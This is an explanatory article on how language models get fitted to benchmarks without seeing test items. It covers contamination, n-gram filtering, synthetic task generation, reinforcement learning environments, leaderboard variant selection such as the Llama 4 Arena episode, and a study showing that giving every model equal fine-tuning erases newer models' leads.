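# Training to the Test Task: How Language Models Are Fitted to Benchmarks Without Seeing the Test Items

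## What a benchmark score shows, and two ways training can inflate it

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare language models. Each problem comes with an answer or an automatic grader. A program marks the model's answers, and the score is the share that are correct. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and outsiders read them as evidence of what the model can do.

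A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on the test problems themselves, which researchers agree is against the rules, or by training it on the same kind of problem without using the test problems. Researchers disagree about whether the second practice is fair preparation, a mild form of cheating or simply how models improve. The disagreement matters because nearly every published comparison of models relies on benchmark scores.

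*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes how benchmarks usually work. Researchers split their data into a training set and a test set, let model builders do anything they like with the training set, and rank the models on the test set. GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic, works this way. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had people write about 8,500 word problems, kept roughly a thousand for testing and released the rest for training. Each problem takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and only the final answer is scored.

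One such question, with its answer, is an item. The test task is the kind of problem the benchmark sets, including its subject, its format and the way it is graded. Here, the task is to solve short arithmetic stories in English, marked on the final number. The thousand stories matter mainly as a sample of the many similar ones the same writers could have produced. That population of possible items is the benchmark distribution. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) bases its statistics on this idea, treating the questions as draws from an unseen "super-population". In its *New Report* (February 2026), NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. A difference between two models can be statistically significant for benchmark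 accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

Most readers then go further, from "solves problems like these" to "is good at mathematical reasoning". Social scientists call such an ability a construct, a theoretical quantity that, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), nobody can measure directly the way they can measure height. A test has construct validity if it measures what its makers intend. It has content validity, as *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines the term, if its tasks represent all the important aspects of what it is meant to measure. GSM8K requires nothing beyond early algebra, so its content validity as a test of general mathematical reasoning is poor even before anyone trains a model for it.

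A benchmark score therefore supports two inferences, from the items to the distribution and from the distribution to an ability, and training can invalidate either. Training comes in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues this prediction on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the training algorithm makes those with high grades more likely. A base model has gone through pretraining only.

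### One problem at five distances

In one item from the GSM8K test set, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, and the model has to work out how much she makes each day. Nine eggs remain, so the answer is $18. The table lists five kinds of training text, each less similar to this item than the one above it.

| Distance from the item | Training text | What a model could learn |
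|---|---|---|
| The item verbatim | Janet's problem word for word, with the answer $18 | To produce 18 after this string of words |
| A paraphrase | The same ducks and numbers, with "produce" for "lay" and "morning meal" for "breakfast" | To produce 18 after this story, however worded |
| The same template | Omar's hens lay 25 eggs; he eats five, bakes with six and sells the rest at $3 each, which makes $42 | A recipe: subtract twice, then multiply |
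| Other word problems, same answer format | Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and to half as many in May, which makes 72 | How to turn a short story into sums and set out the result |
| General mathematical text | A textbook chapter on multiplication and unit prices | Arithmetic and its vocabulary |

When a model trains on the exact test items, its score can become meaningless. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on the GSM8K test set. The models' scores rose from 14.6 and 28.7 percent to 100 percent for both. Evidence from a harder benchmark, MATH, suggests that they learned little arithmetic from this training. For *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers pretrained models on text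 that included copies of the MATH test set. Scores rose with the number of copies, but the gains did not hold on two modified versions of the test. These models were very small, some with under 100 million parameters, and a larger one might learn more from the same text.

Paraphrasing the test items before training on them barely reduces the inflation. When Yang and colleagues trained the same two models on reworded items, the models scored 86.7 and 95.3 percent, and the second score is almost as misleading as a score of 100.

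If the training data shares only a template with Janet's problem, it doesn't contain the answer, and the model has to do some arithmetic. The model may still have learned only a set of fixed procedures. If the training text happened to contain the template of every test item, a model could get close to full marks and then fail on a story with a different structure. Cobbe and colleagues saw this danger and told their writers to avoid shared templates, but Yang and colleagues found a GSM8K test problem about the ages of Emil, his father and his brother that has the same template as a training problem about Diane, Alex and Allison.

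To test how much models depend on the exact numbers they have seen, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K items into templates, generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models. They reported lower scores on the variants, offered contamination as one explanation, and conjectured that the models replay reasoning steps from their training data. The evidence for that claim now looks much weaker. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran 20 of the models with a statistical method that allows for some questions being harder than others, and only eight showed a significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had claimed, and this accounted for half of the remaining cases. In five of the eight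 models, the effect was not significant under any of four alternative prompts. Some models do seem to do worse when only the numbers change, but the result does not show that language models in general replay reasoning from their training data.

The problem about Natalia's clips comes from the GSM8K training set, and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) uses it as its sample problem. Training on similar text can raise a score considerably. For *TinyGSM* (2023), researchers used GPT-3.5 to write a large set of GSM8K-style problems with solutions in Python, then fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. Its score on the test set rose from 44.6 to 68.2 percent. Provided the synthetic problems did not accidentally reproduce test items, this is a real gain on the benchmark distribution, and the model would also do better on new problems of the same kind. The score misleads only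 readers who take it as a measure of general mathematical ability.

The usual reading of a high score is safest when a model has trained on general mathematical text, because a model that learned arithmetic from textbooks and then solves the duck problem has applied something it learned elsewhere. A low score is harder to interpret, because it can understate the skill of a base model that might know the arithmetic but lack practice with the format. Cobbe and colleagues found that a GPT-3 model with six billion parameters solved 20.6 percent of the test problems when they fine-tuned it to write out its steps, about fifteen points more than the 5.2 percent it solved when they fine-tuned it to give only the answer.

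### Contamination and training on the test task

Item-level contamination is the presence of a benchmark's test items, or near-copies of them, in a model's training data. Most accounts also count paraphrases, which researchers call semantic duplicates. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) defines contamination more broadly, as any leak of information that gives a signal for the correct answer to at least one test example.

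Training on the test task is any use of knowledge about evaluation tasks during a model's training. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) introduced the term in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, a study of 56 base models, and insist that the practice "is not a malpractice". The standard example is fine-tuning on GSM8K training problems, such as the one about Natalia's clips, to do well on test problems, such as the one about Janet's ducks. The taxonomy also distinguishes the practice from contamination, classifying it as "prior task understanding".

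The template case is hard to classify as either contamination or training on the test task. Omar's $42 is not the answer to Janet's problem, but the method that produces it is a strong hint, and Yang and colleagues left the question open. General mathematical text is also hard to classify, because its status depends on why the developer chose it. A textbook included to give the model a broad education is ordinary training data, but the same textbook counts as training on the test task if the developer picked it because it raised GSM8K scores. Contamination depends on what the data contains, while training on the test task depends on how the developer used what it knew, so a developer who deliberately paraphrases test items is doing both.

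A score alone may not show which of these took place. In the taxonomy's experiments, GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, received extra pretraining on either test data or other examples of the same tasks (summarization and question answering). The two kinds of data mostly helped about equally. Only deliberate fine-tuning on the test set consistently beat everything else.

### What text matching can remove

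Developers try to remove test items from their training data, usually by searching for shared n-grams, which are runs of n words or tokens. A program cuts each test item into overlapping n-grams, searches the training data for them, and flags the item or deletes the matching text when it finds enough matches. Developers differ on how much text must match, as Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) document in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*. For GPT-3, OpenAI treated a single shared run of 8 to 13 tokens as contamination, depending on the benchmark. For GPT-4, it checked three random strings of 50 characters. Google's PaLM team required matches for over 70 percent of an item's n-grams, and Meta's Llama 2 team allowed small mismatches within a run.

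These rules can miss real contamination and also flag text that is unrelated to the test. Singh and colleagues compared several of them across 13 benchmarks and found that they miss contamination that measurably raises scores when they require matches longer than eight tokens or ignore strings that are rare in the training data. Stock phrases can cause false matches. Yang and colleagues give the example of two unrelated group theory questions that match because both offer the same four combinations of "true" and "false" as answers.

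Janet's problem and its paraphrase never share more than four words in a row, so a search for ten-word runs misses the paraphrase. A filter that compares meaning can catch it. Yang and colleagues retrieved the training examples closest in meaning to each test item, then asked GPT-4 whether any of them restated it. But this filter also compares individual items, so it can't detect training on different problems of the same kind. The problems about Natalia's clips and Janet's ducks have hardly a phrase in common, but both are short stories that require a few sums. A filter that removed every such problem would have to remove much of school arithmetic, including GSM8K's own training problems.

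### Empty gains and narrow gains

The general worry is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. Its familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the two. The law is weak if ξ follows a normal distribution. But if ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then a higher score tends to go with a lower G among the very highest values of M.

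The law covers two different failures on benchmarks. One is an empty gain, in which the score rises but skill does not. If the model has memorized that Janet makes $18, M rises through ξ alone and G does not change. This resembles what *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) lists as causal Goodhart, in which an intervention on the metric may not affect the goal.

A narrow gain is a real improvement in skill, but it covers less than the score suggests. Suppose people care equally about ten skills and a benchmark tests one of them. If training raises that skill from 30 to 90 percent and leaves the other nine unchanged, the score rises by 60 points but average ability rises by only six. The average would rise more if training also improved the other skills, which is called transfer, and less if it made them worse. Among models that nobody had prepared for the benchmark,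 the tested skill may have been a decent guide to the rest. Targeted training can take a model outside the range where that held, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes as extremal Goodhart.

Detecting the two failures takes different tests. An evaluator could catch the model that memorized Janet's answer by giving it a thousand new arithmetic stories. But a model that had drilled on arithmetic stories and could do nothing else would still score well, because its skill at them is real. To detect that limitation, the evaluator has to use tasks unlike those in GSM8K and decide which of them matter.

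## How knowledge of a test enters training

A developer can use what it knows about a benchmark at every stage of building a model, from choosing the pretraining text to choosing which finished version to release. Developers disclose some of these uses in their documentation, but others leave almost no evidence for outsiders. The pretraining cases below come from models of 2023 and 2024, and practice may have changed since. The cases from later stages are more recent.

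### Exam practice in pretraining

By late 2023, it was no longer safe to assume that a base model had no training in answering questions. Instruction data, which pairs requests with good responses, is normally used in fine-tuning, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point to three open model families, Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo, whose developers mixed it into pretraining. For StableLM 2, Stability AI instead reworked some of the pretraining datasets to more closely resemble question answering and similar tasks.

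The statement that the Danube flows through ten countries can easily be recast as a question about how many countries the river crosses, with four lettered options and a letter for the answer. The model still learns about the Danube, but it also learns to answer questions with lettered options by giving a letter. That second skill helps on MMLU, a widely cited benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

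All of the developers named here described what they did, so in these cases outsiders can find out by reading the reports. The label on a model doesn't show whether its training included exam practice. Hugging Face, which hosts models and ran a popular leaderboard, separated "pretrained" models from instruction-tuned ones to keep comparisons fair, but a model with exam practice in its pretraining data still counted as pretrained.

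When a developer discloses nothing, the model's behavior may still show signs of training for the test task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues looked at two other benchmarks, ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense), which evaluators usually score without showing the model a lettered list of options. Scored that way, models trained after November 2023 had no visible advantage over older models trained with the same amount of computation. When the researchers posed the same questions in MMLU's format, with lettered options, an advantage appeared. Practice with the format explains this better than memory of the questions, which should have helped in both formats. The newer models also gained much less from additional training on such tasks, as expected if they had already had some. This evidence is about groups of models, and it would be hard to use it to establish what one developer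 did to one model.

### Mixtures chosen by benchmark score

Pretraining text comes from web pages, code, books, scientific papers and other sources. Developers usually decide how much of each to use by ablation, which means changing one ingredient, training again and comparing the results. A developer might train several small models on different mixtures, run the same benchmarks on all of them and use the best mixture for the large model. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, Google chose the mixture for Gemma and Meta the mixture for Llama 3 through extensive ablations of this kind. In the same way, a developer can tune a filter that separates good web pages from bad ones, or even rank individual documents by how much they help on a benchmark.

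None of the chosen text has to resemble a test question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that such models may train on the test task "implicitly", and the word matters because developers can fit a model to a benchmark without intending to. Recasting documents as exam questions is deliberate targeting, at least of a format. Picking a mixture by its scores can also be deliberate, but a developer who only wants a better model may consult the same few scores at every decision and end up with a model that suits those benchmarks in particular.

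Drift can add up to a lot even when each step is small. Suppose a developer makes fifty decisions, each between two options, and always takes the option that scores higher on one benchmark. Each option's effect on the score has a general part, which would show up in any reasonable test of ability, and a part specific to this benchmark. Suppose the two parts vary independently from option to option, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of half a point. The total effect then has a standard deviation σ of about 0.71 points, and the better of two options beats the average by σ/√π, or about 0.4 points. After fifty decisions, the score is about 20 points higher than if the developer had chosen at random. Ten of those points reflect general ability, and the other ten are specific to the benchmark even though the developer wasn't trying to gain them.

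The numbers are invented, and the split is even because both parts were given the same spread. A developer who averages over many unrelated benchmarks will do better, because the peculiar parts tend to cancel. They won't cancel where the benchmarks share a peculiarity, for instance if they all use short questions that a program can mark.

An outsider probably could not detect this kind of selection by inspecting the data. A published dataset shows how much code and how many web pages went into a model, but the reasons for those proportions are in the developer's experimental records. Searching the Gemma or Llama 3 pretraining data for test items would not reveal the selection either, because it does not require test items to be in the data.

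### Synthetic tasks in a benchmark's format

After pretraining, developers often want examples of a specific kind of work, and the internet may not have enough of them. For example, Terminal-Bench tests agents, which are models that act over many steps, on tasks they carry out by typing commands into a computer terminal. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 each have 89 tasks, which would be far too few to train on even if that were allowed, so researchers now create similar tasks.

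*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes one such effort, by researchers at Chinese universities and Alibaba. Their system is almost entirely automatic. A planning agent picks an area of professional work, a research agent reads documentation and issue reports about it, and a construction agent builds a task. Each task follows the format in the Terminal-Bench paper, with an instruction, a working environment, a reference solution, a program that checks the result and some configuration settings. Another agent, which has seen only the instruction and the environment, then tries to solve the task.

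That trial run often exposes tasks that are easier than they look. In one task, the solver had to calibrate data from a radio telescope, but the construction agent had supplied a tool that already did the numerical fitting, so the solver only had to call it. The system removed the fitting routines and tried again, and the solver then had to write its own. Accepted tasks can then be extended with requirements that build on the earlier work.

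The result was 1,535 tasks in 25 professional fields, including payroll and agriculture. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attempted each task twice, and after filtering, the researchers kept 2,852 records of its commands and the terminal's output. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, on these records, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 46.8 to 60.7 percent. Its scores also rose on the other eleven benchmarks they tried, nine of which do not involve terminals.

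The training resembled the test in its software as well as its subject. The teacher model produced its records through Terminus 2, a program that relays commands and results between a model and a terminal, and Zou and colleagues used the same program to test the student model on Terminal-Bench. This approach is not unusual. Zou and colleagues compare their results with those of more than a dozen other methods for synthesizing terminal tasks, whose developers also tested them on Terminal-Bench. The training sets for those methods range from about three thousand records to nearly half a million.

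Zou and colleagues took some care to show that their tasks did not copy the benchmarks. They compared the 1,535 training instructions with 3,251 evaluation instances, which covered all twelve benchmarks, in two stages:

- A program searched for identical texts and for shared runs of 13 or 14 tokens, and found none. It also measured looser overlap in words and short phrases. On a measure of shared vocabulary where 1 means identical, no pair scored above 0.084.
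- For each benchmark, the researchers took the pairs with the most overlap, 190 in all, and had a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read both texts in full. It judged none of them to be contaminated or even uncertain.

The second stage defined contamination fairly strictly. A training task counted as contaminated if it was a copy or light paraphrase of a test item, or if it changed the names but kept the distinctive structure and the solution. By that standard, the problem about Omar's hens would probably count as a copy of the one about Janet's ducks.

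The check makes it unlikely that the researchers' tasks reproduce test items, but it is less likely to catch a task with the same content in entirely different words. Of about five million possible pairs, the language model read 190, selected because they shared words or phrases. For GSM8K, which has 1,319 test questions, it read 15 pairs. A search by meaning, like the one Yang and colleagues used for GSM8K, would be better at finding reworded duplicates. Still, two versions of one technical task would normally share some unusual vocabulary, and the overlap here is very low.

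The researchers checked the instructions but not the 2,852 records that the student model trained on. Checking new training tasks also can't show whether Qwen3.5-27B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already been trained on the test items.

The more important limit is the definition of contamination. Zou and colleagues do not count shared tools, domain knowledge or common patterns of work as contamination. The rule is reasonable, but shared tools and patterns of work make up much of a test task, so a model can be thoroughly trained on the test task and still get a clean result. In this case the training is public because the researchers published their method. A company that did the same thing privately could truthfully report that it had found no contamination, and outsiders could not learn of the practice from its report.

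### Reinforcement learning environments

Reinforcement learning requires problems and a way to grade the model's attempts at them. The problem, the setting in which the model works and the grader make up an environment, and an item in an agent benchmark has the same parts. Zou and colleagues used their tasks only to collect fine-tuning examples, but anyone who builds an instruction, a workspace and a checking program in the style of Terminal-Bench has most of what a reinforcement learning environment needs.

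The main testimony about how companies choose their environments comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs SSI. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he tried to explain why models do so well on hard evaluations yet, when asked to fix a bug, may introduce a second bug and then bring back the first. He said that nobody had to think much about which data to use in pretraining, because they used all of it, but that reinforcement learning requires choosing from a huge variety of environments. From what he hears, every company has teams that produce new environments, and he thinks these teams take inspiration from the evaluations.

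Sutskever says this happens "inadvertently", but he imagines a researcher who thinks "I want the evals to look great" and then asks what training would help. That is targeting, even if the researcher never looks at a test item and regards the work as ordinary product improvement. Drift would be more like a team building environments for many purposes and keeping those that raise the scores on its dashboard. A company could easily do both, and the people involved might not distinguish between them.

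Patel replied to the point about evaluations by saying that the real "reward hacking" comes from human researchers who are too focused on evaluations. Reward hacking is the field's term for earning a high grade without doing what the grader was meant to encourage. Sutskever then compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and contrasted that student with one who does well after 100 hours and will probably have the better career. He said that developers collect every competitive programming problem they can find and then generate more by varying them.

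This evidence is suggestive but thin. Sutskever named no company or environment, passed on part of the account as hearsay, and offered all of it as one of two possible explanations. He is well placed to hear about such a practice, and it would be an obvious one for a company that wants good launch results. But his remarks can't establish how common it is or how much of any model's score it accounts for.

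Outsiders would have trouble checking for this kind of training. The model learns from its own output, which the company has no reason to publish, and a search for phrases shared with the test could examine little besides the instructions. If those are newly written, the search should find no matches, as happened with the terminal tasks. Outsiders would then have to rely on disclosure by the company or its employees.

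### Choosing which model to release

By the end of development, a company usually has several candidate models of similar overall quality but with different strengths. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes the final choice as a compromise across many evaluations, in which a clear lead on a prominent leaderboard can be decisive. The benchmark therefore helps determine which model the public gets, even though no model is trained on it at this stage.

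Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard run by the organization LMArena. A visitor types a request, two anonymous language models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model then estimates each language model's skill from these votes. Arena has no fixed list of questions to leak, so item-level contamination is less of a worry, but a company can still enter many private variants of a model and publish only one.

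Testing several variants on Arena and releasing the one with the highest score raises the expected score for two reasons. First, votes are finite, so each variant's estimated skill β̂ contains some error, and the highest of N estimates tends to be one whose error was favourable. In symbols, E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ] whenever N is at least two and the estimates vary. The gain from this error shrinks as new votes come in after release. Second, the variants really do differ, and the winner may suit Arena's voters better than the rest, an advantage that new votes don't remove.

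The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. Using a simulation, Singh and colleagues report a gain of roughly 100 points from testing ten variants in one passage and roughly 50 points from testing twenty in another, figures that seem inconsistent. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says that it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. This answers the point about luck, but on fit, LMArena replies that any larger gain must come from a substantially better model, which assumes that a model is better if it pleases Arena's voters more.

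Singh and colleagues also tested this on the real LMArena leaderboard. Many of them work at Cohere, which competes there, and they entered pairs of Cohere's models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were around 20 points either way, so the gap is ordinary noise, as LMArena says, but a company allowed to keep the higher score would still benefit from it. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Their margins also overlap, but chance is a less plausible explanation for a gap of 38 points than for one of 17.

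Entering variants also gives a company data. If it serves its own models, it sees every request that Arena's visitors send to them, and those requests come from the benchmark distribution. To estimate how much this data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70 percent lifted the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style requests, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena points out that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to human votes. The result does show that training on data from a test's users can improve scores on a closely related test.

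Outsiders normally cannot see a company's selection among candidate models, because the company never releases the rejected ones. Arena is an exception, since the public takes part in the testing. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google in about 5,800 battles they collected between January and March 2025. They could not see how those variants scored, so the gain from choosing among them remains unknown. LMArena says that any provider may test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that it publishes scores only for models that are publicly available. The programmer Simon Willison replied that this is the problem, because a company can discard low scores without anyone seeing them.

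Meta's 27 variants came just before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. In the launch announcement, quoted in Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* (2025), Meta credited an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model with an Arena score of 1417. That version was different from the one people could download. LMArena said in a statement, also quoted by Willison, that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the entry's battles, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the answers as longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. The downloadable version ranked far lower when LMArena tested it, at 32nd according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

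This looks like deliberate targeting of voters' preferences, if not of any particular question. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and had optimized this one for chat. As heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized entries, and the entry's name included the word "Experimental". Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He was leaving on bad terms, but his claim about a separate model for Arena matches what LMArena had already disclosed.

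Outsiders could confirm the substitution because Meta had published the ordinary Maverick, so LMArena could test it under the same conditions. A mismatch between two reported scores would be much weaker evidence of a substitution. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) notes that Anthropic reported 26.9 percent for its Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench, a test of office automation, while Meta reported 50.3 percent for the same model. Marie attributes gaps of that size to differences in the benchmark version, the surrounding software, the tools and budgets, or the scoring, any of which can change a score even if the model stays the same.

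## The view that task training is fair preparation and should be equalized

Outsiders can rarely discover how a developer prepared a model for a benchmark, so a rule against such preparation would be hard to enforce. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think outsiders should not try to enforce one. They assume that, in general, nobody can effectively detect, disallow or discourage training on the test task, and they expect the ways of doing it to multiply. They propose equal preparation instead, in which the evaluator fine-tunes every model on the same task data before testing it. In direct evaluation, the usual practice, the evaluator tests each model as its developer released it.

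They also see nothing wrong with the training itself. Much legitimate research tries to close the gap between predicting text, which pretraining teaches, and answering questions or solving problems, which people want. A developer who knows which tasks people will set has a good reason to train for them. The researchers state as a premise that the practice is acceptable "or, at least, unavoidable", which are separate claims. Someone who finds training for the test slightly dishonest could still accept equal preparation if they agreed that nobody can stop it.

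"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compares task training to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which lies at 2,340 metres. Runners who had trained at altitude in their home countries coped better with the conditions, and people argued hotly about the results. The organizers still let everyone train at altitude, and athletes came to consider it an excellent way to train. This is a better argument for allowing task training than for equalizing it, since the organizers did not make every runner train there before the race. The purposes also differ, because a race only has to find the fastest runner on the day, whereas people read a benchmark score as evidence about work that the benchmark doesn't include.

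Giving every model the same preparation is partly a return to earlier practice. In the 2010s, researchers had to fine-tune a language model before testing it on a benchmark, and they used the same training data for every model they compared. After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, most evaluators switched to few-shot prompting, putting a handful of solved examples in the prompt. This is simpler, but it is much weaker preparation than the hundreds of thousands of examples that newer models are often trained on.

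### The lead of newer models

To find out how much such training matters, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They included only models that Hugging Face listed as pretrained, and checked that the technical reports did not mention fine-tuning. They split the models at November 2023 because developers' reports began to describe exam practice and similar methods in pretraining around then. They then tested all the models on MMLU and GSM8K.

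A model's score depends heavily on the amount of computation, or compute, that went into its pretraining. To compare newer and older models at equal compute, the researchers fitted this equation to the scores on each benchmark:

A = α·max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

- A is the model's accuracy on the benchmark.
- r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25 percent on MMLU, with its four options, and practically zero on GSM8K, where the model has to produce a number.
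- C is the pretraining compute in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. The researchers estimated it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.
- c_e marks the point of emergence, the compute (on a log scale) below which models only guess. Below that point, the max term is zero.
- α is the slope above that point. Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points.
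- N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal compute.
- ε is random noise.

Suppose that accuracy on MMLU starts to rise from 25 percent at 10²² FLOPs and gains 20 points (an invented figure) with every tenfold increase in compute. An older model with 10²³ FLOPs would then score 45 percent, and a newer model with the same compute would score 45 + θ.

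The researchers estimated the lead, θ, at 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. Both leads were statistically significant in a calculation that grouped models by family, so that five sizes of one model did not count as five independent pieces of evidence. The equation accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation in scores.

Next, they fine-tuned all 56 models, with three passes through the data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematical problems from two public collections. Afterwards, the difference between newer and older models was about half a point on both benchmarks and no longer statistically significant. Many of the older models had scored no better than guessing and gained ten points or more, while the newer models gained comparatively little, presumably because they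 had already had similar training.

They found similar results in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. The newer models led by 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K, and equal preparation reduced the gaps to 0.1 and 2.7 points.

### Practice with the task or memory of the items

Newer models might also have scored higher because their training data included the test questions. Almost all of the models came out after both benchmarks were public, and copies of the questions had more time to appear online before later web crawls.

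The researchers first tested whether task training alone could produce such a lead. They fine-tuned a copy of each older model with at least 7·10²¹ FLOPs for one pass over task data. The copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models did. When the researchers then fine-tuned both groups, the gap fell to 0.6 points. Training on other questions can therefore explain the whole lead, though these results don't rule out memorization of the test items.

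Changing a benchmark's format helps to separate the two because it changes the task but not the content of the questions. In MMLU's format, the question about the Danube comes with four lettered options. In cloze scoring, the evaluator gives the model only the question, calculates how likely the model is to continue with each candidate answer, such as "eight" or "ten", and counts the most likely one as its choice. A model can have learned the answer and still do badly with lettered options. Small models, for example, have a strong tendency to choose A.

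Evaluators normally use cloze scoring for ARC and HellaSwag, and with it newer and older models differed by only 0.1 points on ARC and 1.2 on HellaSwag. When the researchers switched to lettered options, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. On MMLU they made the opposite change, from lettered options to cloze scoring, and the newer models' lead of about 7 points shrank to a difference of 0.8. The researchers conclude that newer models do better on MMLU largely because they are better at multiple choice, and don't necessarily know more.

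The MMLU result alone would not rule out memorization. A model that had memorized test items with their answer letters might recall "B" when it saw the options, but that wouldn't help it under cloze scoring. The results on ARC and HellaSwag are harder to explain this way, since evaluators don't normally present those questions with lettered options.

GSM8K has no answer options to add or remove, so the explanation for the largest lead in the study rests on the fine-tuning results. These are some evidence against memorization, because a model that had memorized test answers should keep part of its advantage after every model has practised on other problems. But memorized answers would help little on questions that a well-practised model can solve anyway. Hugging Face's staff also named GSM8K as one of two benchmarks that had ended up in instruction data, which is some reason to suspect memorization.

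Hugging Face replaced the benchmarks on its leaderboard in June 2024, partly to escape contamination. Its staff thought existing models were uncontaminated on three of the new benchmarks. Access to the questions in GPQA, a knowledge test, was restricted, and MuSR (reasoning) and MMLU Pro (a successor to MMLU with ten options per question) were very new. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran their comparison on these three and two others, BBH (reasoning) and the MATH problems at the highest difficulty level. They reused the models they had already fine-tuned and did not adapt the training data to the new tests. The table gives the gap between newer and older models at equal compute, in percentage points.

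| Benchmark | Gap in direct evaluation | Gap after equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, with lettered options | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, with lettered options | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH, top level | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Newer models led on all five of the replacement benchmarks, including the three that Hugging Face thought were uncontaminated. On GPQA and MuSR, the lead disappeared after the models were trained on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Training on the test task can therefore affect scores even when no test items have leaked.

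On MMLU Pro and MATH, the remaining gaps were statistically significant. The researchers suspect that their practice material did not fit these tests well enough. Most of their multiple-choice practice questions had four options, so they cut MMLU Pro's questions to four. Newer models then led by 4.9 points in direct evaluation, and equal preparation reduced that lead to 1.6 points, which was not significant. For MATH, the researchers point to the heavy use of equation formatting but report no similar experiment, so newer models may simply have been better at hard mathematics.

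### Rankings, progress and emergence

Equal preparation changes the models' ranking as well as the gaps between their scores. On GSM8K, the 56 models moved by an average of 7.7 places, and one moved by 21. On MMLU, the average was 4.8 places and the largest shift was 16.

Equal preparation also changes how whole model families compare. Pythia was trained on a curated collection that probably contains little exam material, while Alibaba included instruction data in the pretraining of Qwen 1.5. In direct evaluation, Qwen 1.5 beats both Pythia and Llama 2 at a given level of compute, and no Pythia model does better than guessing. After equal preparation, all three families improve with compute along nearly the same line, though someone who saw only the direct scores might conclude that there is no point in making Pythia larger.

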